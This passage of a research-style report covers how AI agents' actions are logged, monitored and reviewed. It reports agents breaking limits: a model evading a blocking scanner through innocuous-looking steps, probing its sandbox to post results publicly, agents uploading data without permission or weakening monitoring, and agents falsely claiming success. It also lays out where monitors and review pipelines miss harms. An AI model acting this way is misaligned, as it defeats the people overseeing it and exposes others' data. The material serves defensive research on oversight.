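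The recording did not measurably slow the agents. However, the researchers ran each timed task only ten times with recording and ten times without, and run times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have shown up.

System-level recording would show the agent's machine connecting to the storage service, but not the change to the folder's permissions, which happens on the service's own computers. It also leaves out most operations on files that are already open, so it can show that a program opened a file for writing but not what it wrote. An investigator would still need the storage service's effect log.

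The network record is worth keeping because an agent's finished work may not show where it sent data along the way. Bühler and colleagues summarise two recent cases at OpenAI. In one, an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without permission, solely to get a web address it could cite. In the other, agents that were supposed to use local files passed a spreadsheet to each other through a public file-hosting service.

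### A judge that inspects the environment

A reviewer can also look for harm directly in the system the agent worked on. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two AI judges built on the same model. One read the trace and the agent's final message. The other saw neither, but could inspect the files, accounts and other data the agent left behind.

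Both judges gave a verdict on 127 confirmed harms. Both caught 66, only the environment judge caught 33, only the trace judge caught 10, and both missed 18. The environment judge found 78% of the harms and the trace judge 60%. Flagging a run whenever either judge reported harm raised the share to 86%.

This extra coverage came with more false alarms. Among 86 harmless runs, the trace judge raised six and the two judges together raised 15. On one set of tasks, the environment judge cost about 51 cents per run with GPT-4.1 and less than four cents with a DeepSeek model. Setia and colleagues recommend it for finding gaps in a test suite but do not propose running it continuously.

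Giving one judge both sources made it less thorough. On the same 150 runs, it made 12.6 tool calls on average, compared with 24.1 for the judge that saw only the environment. A judge that has an account of what happened seems to do less checking of its own.

These figures do not measure how well either judge would detect a reversed harm. The environment judge inspects the system after the agent has finished, so at 15:00 it would find the same private folder as the engineer. It failed in one case because it had no copy of the earlier state and could not tell files the agent had deleted from files that had never existed. In another case, it inspected the system before the harm had taken effect. The 10 cases that only the trace judge caught may be important for detecting transient episodes despite their small number, because in eight of them the agent had complied with a harmful instruction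 but left the environment unchanged.

### Whether reading the logs is worth the cost

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should routinely read the full record of a run. Two runs can produce the same output even though one included a dangerous step. An agent that fails because of a typing error also poses a different risk from one that fails by deleting a branch of the code.

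Their main demonstration uses a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline. They read the logs of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the benchmark's 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions and expected answers that broke the airline's own policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. This is strong evidence that scores can be misleading, but the problem the scores hid was bad grading rather than harm.

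Another of their findings is more relevant to safety. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

Someone who cares only about the outcomes of a deployed agent's actions still needs the log, because copied invoices are part of the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues give a less direct reply to the objection that only outcomes matter in the real world. They argue that a test exists to predict future behaviour, and that a dangerous step in one successful run is a warning about the next.

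The objection that traces take too much work to review is harder to dismiss. A long trace can run to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a language model that judges it may make mistakes that someone else has to check. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than carrying out the task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than running more tests. Harms that a company can name in advance take even less work to find. For example, a simple program can search the effect log for public folders, so the language model only has to look for harms that nobody anticipated.

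### What a usable record contains

The record needs timestamps from one clock, or from clocks whose differences are known, because a small clock error can put the events of such a short episode in the wrong order. Suppose someone downloads an invoice at 14:03, but the clock on the server that keeps the access log is three minutes fast. The log shows the download at 14:06, after the folder closed, and an investigator might assume that it came from an employee with permission. Kekatos and colleagues studied three collections of traces, none of which records times, so a rule such as "consent within the past 24 hours" cannot be checked on them. They propose a standard trace format with twelve fields to make such rules usable.

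Each entry should include the value before and after the change. An entry with only "permissions updated" could describe either the opening or the closing of the folder. The earlier value also shows whether a reversal was complete, since an agent might close the folder to the public but leave it open to more employees than before. Storing both values takes little space for permissions, but for file contents it means keeping extra copies of customer data, including data that a customer has asked the company to delete. A fingerprint of the contents is smaller and reveals less, but it shows only that the contents changed and cannot be used to restore them.

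The record must also identify which agent acted. Agents often hand parts of a task to subagents that they start themselves. If two subagents share an account, and one opens the folder and the other closes it, the effect log shows one actor and neither subagent's trace contains the whole episode. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes the training of a model for office work, in which the system gives each run its own identifier and records which run started which. The system joins these records when all the runs have finished, then seals them before grading.

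Sealing a record at the end of a run protects it only from later changes. An agent that can write to the log during the run can remove an entry before the seal, so each entry should go immediately to storage the agent cannot alter. Entries stored this way may still be misleading. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that flags a payment unless the recipient came from a legitimate source earlier in the trace. An attacker who planted one line in material the agent read could defeat the rule in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers closed this loophole by tying each recipient to the specific lookup that produced it.

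Fingerprints alone do not make a record trustworthy either. Gao altered 48 copies of test evidence, and a check that used only fingerprints accepted 36 of them. The files in those 36 were intact, but the record assigned them to the wrong run or settings.

Companies must also keep records for longer than the longest possible delay between an action and its review. If a company starts reviewing its logs on the first of each month and takes a week, it may not examine an episode that happens just after one review begins until 38 days later. If it deletes logs after 30 days, the record would be gone by then. The UK AI Security Institute could investigate its July incident because it had kept the traces.

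Keeping traces longer increases the privacy risk, since they often contain whatever customer data the agent read. A company can reduce this risk by, for example, keeping full traces for a few months and records of permission changes for a year. When traces are shared with independent evaluators, Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and restricting access.

Finally, the record should show where it is incomplete. An empty log satisfies the rule "the folder is never public", so a checker that ignores missing entries will pass any episode that falls in a gap. Missing evidence can also make a checker report a failure that didn't happen. When Gao removed the required fields from copies of 192 customer service runs, a simple checker marked every copy as a failure, although the agents had met the requirement in 187 of the originals. A version that first tested whether the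 evidence was complete marked every copy as unknown. Likewise, if the storage service's log is missing from 14:00 to 14:10, the checker should report "unknown" for the folder rule.

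## How monitors read agent activity, and when they step in

A record helps detect an episode only if it is read. A company whose agents take thousands of actions a day doesn't have enough staff to read every record, so a monitor reads them first. It divides the activity into units, scores how harmful each unit looks and passes the high-scoring units to a person, who decides whether the activity was harmful and what to do about it. An episode can go undetected at any of these steps.

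### How much a monitor reads at once

A monitor can read a single action, a short sequence of actions, a whole run or several runs together. Each of these shows a different part of the public folder episode.

| Unit | What the monitor sees | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | A request to make a folder public, and later a separate request to make it private | Why the agent opened the folder, and how long it stayed open |
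| Short sequence | The opening, the test and the closing together | The opening, if the agent did many other things before closing the folder |
| Whole run | Everything in the trace, including the closing message | Four minutes of exposure buried in hours of ordinary work |
| Several runs | How often agents open customer folders | The details of any one exposure |

A monitor can react at 14:00, when the agent makes the folder public and before anyone can download an invoice, only if it judges each action individually. But an employee publishing a brochure would send the same command, so the monitor also needs to know what the folder contains. It would probably rate the 14:04 request as the safest action of the run, because making customer data private is good practice. To detect that the data was public in between, the monitor has to read both requests together.

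OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which checks on single actions failed. An internal model, built to work alone for long periods, tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. An automatic scanner blocked the attempt, but the model then got past it in several steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. The model stated, both to the user and in its recorded reasoning, that it was trying to avoid the scanner, so a monitor reading the steps together could have seen their purpose.

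A whole run contains more evidence, but the way a monitor combines that evidence can hide a short episode. Suppose it scores each of 60 actions from 0 to 1, giving 0.9 to the opening of the folder and 0.02 to everything else. The average is about 0.03, which looks harmless. Using the highest score instead keeps the 0.9 but makes false alarms more likely. If each action in a harmless run has an independent 0.5% chance of scoring above the alarm threshold, a run of 60 actions has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

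A language model that reads the whole run makes a similar mistake if its instructions are to judge whether the agent finished the job properly. The folder is private and the test passes, so the answer is yes. The instructions should also require the model to report whether customer data was exposed at any point.

A monitor can detect some episodes, such as an exposure that one subagent begins and another ends, only by reading several runs together. Doing so also reveals habits. An engineer might treat one four-minute exposure as a slip, but six in a week suggest that the agent regularly exposes folders to get its tests to pass.

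### Four kinds of score

A fixed rule takes an action or a recorded state and returns yes or no. A rule that flags any customer folder made public would catch the example at 14:00, and the engineer would know why the alarm went off. It would miss the exposure if nobody had marked the folder as holding customer data, or if the agent emailed the invoices instead. The rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested caught most of the attacks but raised many false alarms because the traces lacked approvals.

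In a second approach, the monitor scores how unusual the current run is by comparing it with counts from the agent's past runs, such as how often the agent changed permissions. If the agent changed permissions in 2 of its last 1,000 runs, the change at 14:00 gets a high score. If it did so in 300 of them, the same change gets a low score, even though the invoices are just as exposed.

Flagging unusual activity can catch harms that nobody thought to forbid. However, unusual work is often harmless, and a new model or type of task makes almost everything look unusual until the monitor has enough recent runs for comparison.

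Few studies have measured how well such scores work on AI agents. The closest evidence concerns PrefixGuard, a statistical model that learns from past runs which patterns of events come before a failure. It relies on past runs as those scores do, though it does not measure distance from normal behaviour. Duan and colleagues adapted it to predict, when an agent made an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 68% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not recover from, 50% of those by Kimi K2.5 and 16% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reported percentages imply that the test contained 23 unrecovered errors by Sonnet 4.5 and 18 by Kimi, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, a company should not assume that a score that works on one agent will work on its successor.

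A language model can also act as a judge. It receives the task, the trace and a description of what to look for, and returns a verdict or a score, usually with an explanation. It can recognize that the folder held invoices and that the agent opened it only to pass a test, even if no one wrote a rule about folders. It can also misread a long trace or rely too much on the agent's own explanation.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, tested judges on a narrower problem, in which an agent fails to do a task as required but reports that it succeeded. Their dataset has 3,210 runs by three small open models, and 940 of them end in a false report. They measured each judge by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false report a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

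The better judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged 0.78 when given the agent's files and final report but none of the trace. Adding the last 30% of the trace raised the average to 0.83, and adding the whole trace did no better. Xu and colleagues suggest that the end of a run holds most of the relevant evidence and that the rest distracts the judge. A company checking for false reports could therefore save money by reading only the end, but this could miss transient episodes, such as an agent opening and closing a folder in the first half of a run.

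Language-model judges can find serious conduct that test scores leave out. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, used them to search agents' logs and found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers then read a sample of the flagged logs themselves, which can show how many alarms were real but not how many incidents the search missed.

The last kind of score comes from the activations of the agent's model, which are lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations from labelled runs. The probe then takes the activations from a new run and returns a probability that the agent is, for example, about to give a false report. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from its developer usually don't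 have.

Xu and colleagues built a probe that combines activations from the agent's first step, its most recent steps and its current step. The probe's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93, while no judge exceeded 0.84. Its scores were already higher during runs that later ended in a false report, so it could warn of one before the agent finished. However, the probe has learned to detect false claims of success, so it might give the public folder case a low score because the agent's message about the test was true.

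A probe may also learn the wrong thing. In an experiment described in Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, researchers started a subtly harmful answer to a medical, legal or security question on a model's behalf, then let the model continue. A probe read the activations at the point where the model took over and predicted whether it would carry on or correct itself. Always predicting a correction would have been right about 76% of the time, and the best probe was only about five percentage points better.

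When the researchers trained the probe on one subject and tested it on another, it lost its advantage in five of the six combinations. The subject of a question could also be identified almost perfectly from the activations, so the probe may have relied partly on the topic. Zenity has a commercial interest in this result because it sells security for AI agents and argues that customers need detectors built around their own agents. The experiment also used written answers rather than actions, but it gives some reason to test a probe on the agent it will monitor before relying on it.

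### The race between review and reversal

A monitor can check an action before it takes effect, follow the run as it happens or read the record afterwards. Checking first could keep the folder private throughout, but it delays every action checked. Following the run can shorten the exposure. A review after 14:04 is too late to prevent or shorten the exposure, but it can still find the episode, prompt a search of the access log and lead to a warning for the customers.

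How fast a monitor has to be depends on how quickly agents reverse their actions. Suppose every exposure ends in a reversal, the average time to reversal is m minutes, and the agent is equally likely to close the folder in any given minute, however long it has been open. The times then follow an exponential distribution, and the probability that a folder is still open t minutes after onset is

P = e^(−t/m)

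If exposures last four minutes on average, 78% are still open after one minute and 29% after five. After 30 minutes the figure is e^(−7.5), or about 0.06%, so a reviewer who always arrives half an hour after onset would find roughly one exposure in 1,800 still open.

Under the same assumption, e^(−t/m) is also the share of total exposure time that a monitor can prevent by closing every folder t minutes after onset. Acting after one minute would prevent 78% of the exposure, and acting after 30 minutes would prevent almost none. The delay t runs from onset to response, so a fast monitor helps little if its alarms wait in a queue.

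Real reversal times probably have a longer tail. In ReInBench, some recoveries took many times longer than the median, and many errors were never fixed. Suppose agents never close 10% of the folders they open and close the rest after four minutes on average. About 10% of the folders would still be open after 30 minutes, and nearly all of those would be ones the agent was never going to close. A late review can therefore still stop the longest exposures, though not the brief ones.

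Reviewers who respond late may also dismiss real alarms. A person who receives the folder alarm at 14:30 and finds the folder private is likely to conclude that the monitor made a mistake. The alarm should therefore include the log entries for both changes, and the reviewer should have to judge what happened at 14:00 rather than the folder's current state.

Quickly reversing an action may achieve little, as the case of the long-running model at OpenAI showed. The model was taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it had been told to post its results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

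This leak did little damage because the post contained a useful training technique. People at OpenAI, not the agent, closed the post, but that could not make readers forget what it said. The same would be true if an agent leaked a customer list. The best opportunity to prevent the leak was the hour before publication, when a monitor following the run could have noticed the agent testing its sandbox.

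### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

OpenAI's internal monitoring began as review after the fact. The company announced in March 2026 that it was monitoring more than 99.9% of its internal coding agents' activity. Most of the unmonitored activity came from unusual or local set-ups. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its recorded reasoning. The company passed the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

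The monitor had found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but OpenAI said it had seen no sabotage. The 99.9% figure measures coverage, not detection, because a monitor can read every run and still miss harmful actions. It may also share the agent's blind spots if both use the same model. OpenAI checks each run with several monitors, including older models, which reduces this risk but probably does not remove it.

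When exposures last four minutes, a person who responds within half an hour will usually be investigating after the exposure has ended. This does little to protect the contents of an open folder, but it is still useful, especially for finding out whether an agent has a habit that needs correcting.

After the incidents with the scanner and the public post, OpenAI suspended internal use of the long-running model and built a monitor, which it described in July 2026, that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. OpenAI says monitoring must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" If the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

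To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, but it gives no detection rate. It also notes that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because the recreations were imperfect, so the test is only a rough comparison.

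One of the misses shows how severity can depend on luck. Every command the agent tried was hanging, so it ran one to stop every process it had permission to stop. That command timed out and had no effect. If it had worked, the same decision might have counted as more serious.

The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI reported no serious cases of the model getting around the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the safeguards itself and relies partly on the same monitoring to detect failures.

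By September OpenAI was deploying misalignment monitoring broadly, according to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanied the model. The card also reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have been worse at recognising what the new model does wrong. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring during ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that neither run was stopped automatically.

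### Testing the whole pipeline

Outsiders have little basis for judging how well after-the-fact monitoring of agents' actions works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, looked at what companies publish about this kind of monitoring. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything.

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. Anthropic does not report how many flagged transcripts reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything that employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that this reveals little if employees notice only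 the obvious cases.

A company can act on far fewer harmful runs than its monitor flags, because each later stage misses some. In a hypothetical example, a company monitors 99.9% of its agents' activity, and its monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs it sees. A filter passes on 70% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful runs that reach them. The company would then act on about 50% of all harmful runs, even though it could accurately report the 99.9% and 90% figures.

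GovAI therefore recommends that companies report what share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, what share of synthetic attacks reach a reviewer and what share of those the reviewer escalates. It also asks them to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to make synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

The delay is especially important for transient episodes. Two companies might each detect 90% of exposures, one within a minute and the other the next morning, but only the faster company could have closed any of the folders before the agents did. Some synthetic attacks should also have the agent undo the harm, to test whether reviewers wrongly dismiss an alarm once the system looks normal.

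A future model could learn from these published figures where monitoring is weak. But a company can report what share of attacks its reviewers catch without describing its filters, and customers currently have to trust that the whole system is effective.

### Whether to wait or step in

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the company can let the agent continue or intervene. Waiting may be better because many agents fix their own errors, and an interruption could disrupt the repair. Kapoor and colleagues had language models analyse 1,634 transcripts from three sets of tasks, and found that runs in which the agent corrected an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. The corrections may not have caused the success, because a capable agent is more likely both to notice its errors and to finish the task. Still, stopping every agent at its first error would end many runs that would have succeeded.

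The case for stopping is strongest when harm grows with time. Suppose an agent closes 90% of the folders it opens, after four minutes on average, and an employee finds the rest after ten hours. The average exposure is then

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 600 = 63.6 minutes

The folders that the agent forgets account for 60 of those minutes. A monitor that closed every folder within a minute would remove nearly all of the exposure, but it would also interrupt many agents that would have closed the folder themselves. Interrupting the agent that typed "SEA" into the wrong field would have no similar benefit, because the error harmed nobody while it lasted.

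If a monitor could predict which errors an agent will fix, it could interrupt only for the others. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will fix it. ReCoF reads the task and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. One part is trained on earlier errors to recognize situations that agents tend to recover from, and a language model separately estimates how hard the current error will be to fix. ReCoF combines the two results, taking into account which model the agent runs on.

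| Model the agent runs on | Unrecovered errors found by ReCoF | Share of its warnings that were correct | Unrecovered errors found by the language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7% | 69.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4% | 72.2% | 56.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9% | 71.1% | 44.4% |

ReCoF found more of the lasting errors than the language model alone did, but it still missed between a quarter and two-fifths of them. About three in ten of its warnings were about errors the agent later fixed. Duan and colleagues tested only the predictions, so it is unknown whether intervening on them would help. ReCoF's misses also matter more for harms than for ordinary errors. In the folder calculation, leaving a third of the forgotten folders open would still allow an average exposure of at least 20 minutes.

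A monitor can intervene without ending the run. It could pause the agent and ask the user, as OpenAI's does, or the company's software could make the folder private while the agent carries on. A milder option is to ask the agent to check its own work. When the probe built by Xu and colleagues reported a high risk, their software prompted the agent to compare its claims with what it had done. The software could do this during the run and again before the final report.

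Across two models and three kinds of instruction, this method cut the share of runs ending in a false report by an average of 40.6 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B with neutral instructions, the share fell from 73.6% to 16.4%. For the other model, Gemma3-12B-it, removing the checks during the run and keeping only the final check raised the share from 17.2% to 30.7%. More honest reporting would not recall any invoices, but it might make an agent more likely to mention an exposed folder, which the experiment did not test.

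Waiting makes least sense before an action the agent cannot undo. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a supervising model can step in at that point. The agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. The supervisor sees the run so far and the agent's next action before each refund, order cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task is finished. It can let the action proceed or, only once per run, replace it with another. It does not know whether the run would otherwise succeed.

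To measure the effect of an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulated shop to the moment of the intervention and let the same agent continue five times from the replacement action. They did the same from the agent's original action and compared the success rates, so that the supervisor got no credit for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway. They also deducted five percentage points for every intervention to account for the interruption.

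Five supervisors were tested on 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The average gain per run, after the deduction, ranged from 18.1 percentage points with GPT-6.1 Sol to 29.1 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Haiku 5.5 interrupted only one of the 25 successful runs, while GPT-6 Luna interrupted eight. Most of these unnecessary interventions did no harm because the agent still completed the task.

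The supervisors noticed trouble much more often than they fixed it. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but the interventions raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 30.6 points when supervising live, and by 45.2 points when it saw a complete failed run and chose one action to change. In live runs, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, which didn't prevent the agent from making the same mistake later. For the three other models tested both ways, the difference was too small to be clear. A company should therefore test a supervisor on live runs, even if it explains past failures well.

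Supervision of this kind also uses many tokens. The average run had 17 possible decision points for the supervisor, and the two best supervisors wrote the most at each one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a close second to Gemini, produced about 79,000 tokens per run, roughly nine times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol. Using that many tokens may be reasonable before a company deletes a database or refunds a large sum, but it would be hard to justify for every minor action.

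The agents in ReplayRCA made honest mistakes in a simulation, so the results do not show how supervisors would handle an agent that knowingly exceeded its permissions. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures from which the agent rarely recovered without help. When agents continued from their original actions, those runs succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. This selection made the effect of an intervention easier to measure, but it removed most of the cases in which waiting would have worked. The gains are therefore likely larger than a company would see if it supervised all its agents' ordinary errors this way.

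## Event-window analysis around a suspected incident

When an alarm points to 14:00, an investigator can read the log entries around that time. If one of them records that the agent made a customer folder public, she needs no statistics. Other evidence is harder to judge. If the agent's machine sent 20 megabytes to outside addresses between 14:00 and 14:04, she needs to know how much it normally sends in four minutes to tell whether that is suspicious.

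Economists answer questions like this with an event study, which compares what happened in a window around an event with what would probably have happened without it.

### How an event study works

Most event studies measure how news about a company, such as a merger or an earnings report, affects its share price. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) traces the method to a 1933 study of stock splits. *Econometrics of Event Studies* (Kothari and Warner, 2006) counts 565 event studies in five finance journals between 1974 and 2000.

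The analyst first chooses an event window and a baseline period, which usually comes before the window and does not overlap it. She uses the baseline to predict normal activity, then subtracts the prediction from what she observed. The result is the abnormal value at time t:

A(t) = Y(t) − N(t)

Y(t) is the observed value and N(t) is the predicted one. Adding up the abnormal values over a window of W observations gives the cumulative abnormal value:

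C = A(1) + A(2) + … + A(W)

If the observations vary independently around the prediction with standard deviation σ, the standard error of C is

SE(C) = σ√W

Dividing C by its standard error gives the test statistic:

z = C / (σ√W)

If nothing unusual happened and the variation follows a normal distribution, z exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time.

Suppose the agent's machine normally sends 3 megabytes a minute, with a standard deviation of 1. Between 14:00 and 14:04 it sent 5 megabytes a minute, so each of the four abnormal values is 2 and their sum, C, is 8. The standard error of C is 1 × √4 = 2, so z is 8 / 2 = 4. A z that high would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 windows.

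This calculation treats the normal level as known, but the investigator has to estimate it. If the estimate is a simple average over L baseline minutes, the standard error becomes σ√(W(1 + W/L)). Estimating the level from an hour of data lowers z only from 4 to 3.9.

An average is the simplest prediction. Finance researchers more often use the market model, which also accounts for how the whole stock market moved that day. For agents, the equivalent would include the traffic of the company's other agents, so that a backup affecting every machine does not make one agent look suspicious. MacKinlay compared the two predictions on 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. For announcements with good news, the market model reduced the standard error on the announcement day from 0.130 to 0.104 percentage points.

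MacKinlay warns that a test on a single event is unlikely to be useful, because one company's share price varies so much from day to day. Economists therefore average over many events, and averaging over N independent events divides the standard error by √N. Some agent records are much steadier than share prices. If the number of people with access to a folder has not changed for a month, a single jump is easy to see. The amount of outgoing data varies more, so an investigator may need several episodes to see a pattern.

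### Applying the method to agent records

Applying event studies to the traces of individual agent runs is a proposal, and no published study appears to have done it. Researchers have used similar designs with monthly data to study what happens after software projects adopt coding agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) tracks code changes in four projects over 11 months. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) uses 13-month windows and compares projects that adopted an agent with similar ones that did not. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) also uses matched projects. These designs show how to choose a comparison group, but monthly data are too coarse to detect a short-lived action, such as a folder that was open for four minutes.

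The investigator first needs something to measure over time. Four series seem most useful:

| Series | What a rise might mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | Someone has more access than before | The record must show every grant and removal |
| Files changed | The agent is overwriting or deleting data | Ordinary work also changes many files |
| Outgoing data | The agent is copying data elsewhere | Normal traffic comes in bursts |
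| Error rate | The agent is stuck or has broken something | Most errors harm nobody |

Some logs lack the information needed to build these series. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, compares logging methods on ten criteria, including whether the log contains measurements such as timestamps and whether it shows what the agent had permission to do. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it.

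To combine several runs, the investigator treats the start of the harm in each episode, rather than the alarm, as minute zero and averages the abnormal values at each minute before and after it. If alarms arrive anywhere from one to thirty minutes late, aligning the runs on the alarm would spread a sharp four-minute rise across half an hour.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) examines errors in recorded sessions of coding agents on GitHub. It dates each error to the output where it arose, even if someone confirmed it later. Repeated errors of the same type within one decision count as one event. The study excludes sessions whose sequence of events it could not fully establish, because treating the gaps as free of errors would bias the comparison.

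Averaging episodes aligned on their onset blurs how they end, since some agents close the folder after two minutes and others after ten. A second average, aligned on the reversal, would show what agents usually do just before and after they undo the harm.

### Choosing comparison runs

The ideal comparison run has the same agent and task but lacks the event. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) came close to this by running agents on the same tasks with and without an ordinary obstacle, such as a missing file or a web page that would not load. To compare run lengths across agents and tasks, they divided each run's length by the average for that agent and task without an obstacle.

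Runs with an obstacle took two to three times as many steps as runs without one. Those in which the agent did something unsafe, such as changing access controls or searching through unrelated files, were longer on average than the others. To check the difference, the researchers used a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the labels on the runs and counting how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. The resulting probability was below 0.0004.

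In the experiment, runs with an obstacle had 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 0.41 per 1,000 in 406 runs without one. The second figure comes only from runs where the agent succeeded, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the obstacle. The experiment also compares whole runs rather than a window within each run.

A company investigating a real incident can rarely repeat the run without the event. It can look for earlier runs with the same model, tools and type of task, and compare the suspected run with them at a similar stage. The stage matters because an agent that starts by reading documents and ends by running tests will send more data at some stages than at others, even if nothing is wrong.

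The timing of the event also causes a problem, because agents often open a folder while troubleshooting, when they are already running commands and moving files. Activity after the onset will then be higher than in an average minute, even if opening the folder had no effect.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics*, measured this bias in a study of whether people search Google more after a chatbot answers them. They compared answers that followed a period of active browsing with other moments when the same people had been browsing just as actively but had received no answer. Relative to an ordinary time of day, the increase in searches after these moments was 76% as large as the increase after real answers (95% interval 64% to 88%), so most of the apparent effect came from people already being active.

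When Iannelli and Ai compared the real answers with similarly busy moments instead, the increase fell from 2.87 to 0.79 searches an hour. This comparison may still be biased, because the logs do not record everything that affects when a person asks a question. The data also come from a private panel of web users, so the 76% cannot be applied to agents.

An investigator could easily adapt this check to find out whether loosening a folder's permissions led to extra outgoing data. They could look for times when the same agent had just failed as many tests but left the permissions alone. If outgoing data rose as much after those times, the permission change probably did not cause the rise.

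A simpler way to check the statistics is to run the test on cases where researchers expect no effect on average. Kothari and Warner describe how researchers do this for event-study methods, using randomly chosen companies and dates. A test designed to give false positives 5% of the time should do so in these cases. If a test for harmful agent actions flags 20% of random moments in harmless runs, its standard error is too small.

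Activity often becomes more variable around an event, which makes a z calculated from baseline variation too large. If the agent's outgoing data has a standard deviation of 2 during troubleshooting, instead of the 1 measured in the baseline, the z of 4 in the earlier example falls to 2. With several similar episodes, the investigator can estimate the standard error from the spread of their cumulative values.

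### Why a reversed action can add up to zero

Suppose an agent gives five outside accounts access to a folder at 14:00 and revokes their access at 14:04. An investigator who adds up the permission changes gets +5 − 5 = 0, as if nothing had happened.

An investigator should measure how many permissions on a folder were in force at each moment, rather than adding up the changes. A change and its reversal add up to zero, but harm can happen between them. Adding up changes is often appropriate in finance. If a share price rises 10% and then returns to where it started, an investor who held the share throughout has gained nothing.

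| Measure | Access lasts 4 minutes | Access lasts 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 0 | 0 |
| Number of changes | 10 | 10 |
| Peak above baseline | 5 permissions | 5 permissions |
| Time above baseline | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Area above baseline | 20 permission-minutes | 200 permission-minutes |

The area is the number of extra permissions multiplied by the time they lasted. Five permissions held for four minutes and one held for twenty give the same area, so it is best to report the peak and the duration as well. None of these measures shows how sensitive the folder was or whether anyone used the access.

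The sum of changes also depends on where the window ends. A window that closes at 14:03 gives +5, but one that closes at 14:05 includes the reversal and gives 0, so an investigator could miss the episode.

Cancellation can affect other series too. If an agent deletes 40 files and then restores them, the file count returns to normal, although a program that needed the files in between may have failed. The amount of outgoing data is never negative, but its deviations from normal can still cancel. If the machine sends 2 megabytes a minute more than usual for four minutes and 2 less for the next four, the deviations add up to zero over the eight minutes. Adding up only the amounts above normal would still show the 8 extra megabytes sent in the first four minutes.

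When both increases and decreases matter, the investigator can add up the absolute abnormal values, which ignore the sign. Random variation makes this total positive even when nothing is wrong, so she should subtract the usual absolute value, a, measured in the baseline:

U = the sum of (|A(t)| − a) over the window

An analyst can estimate the standard error of the unsigned measure U by calculating U for many harmless windows of the same length. Unsigned measures have precedents in finance, where Kothari and Warner mention event studies of trading volume and share-price variability, neither of which depends on whether the news was good or bad.

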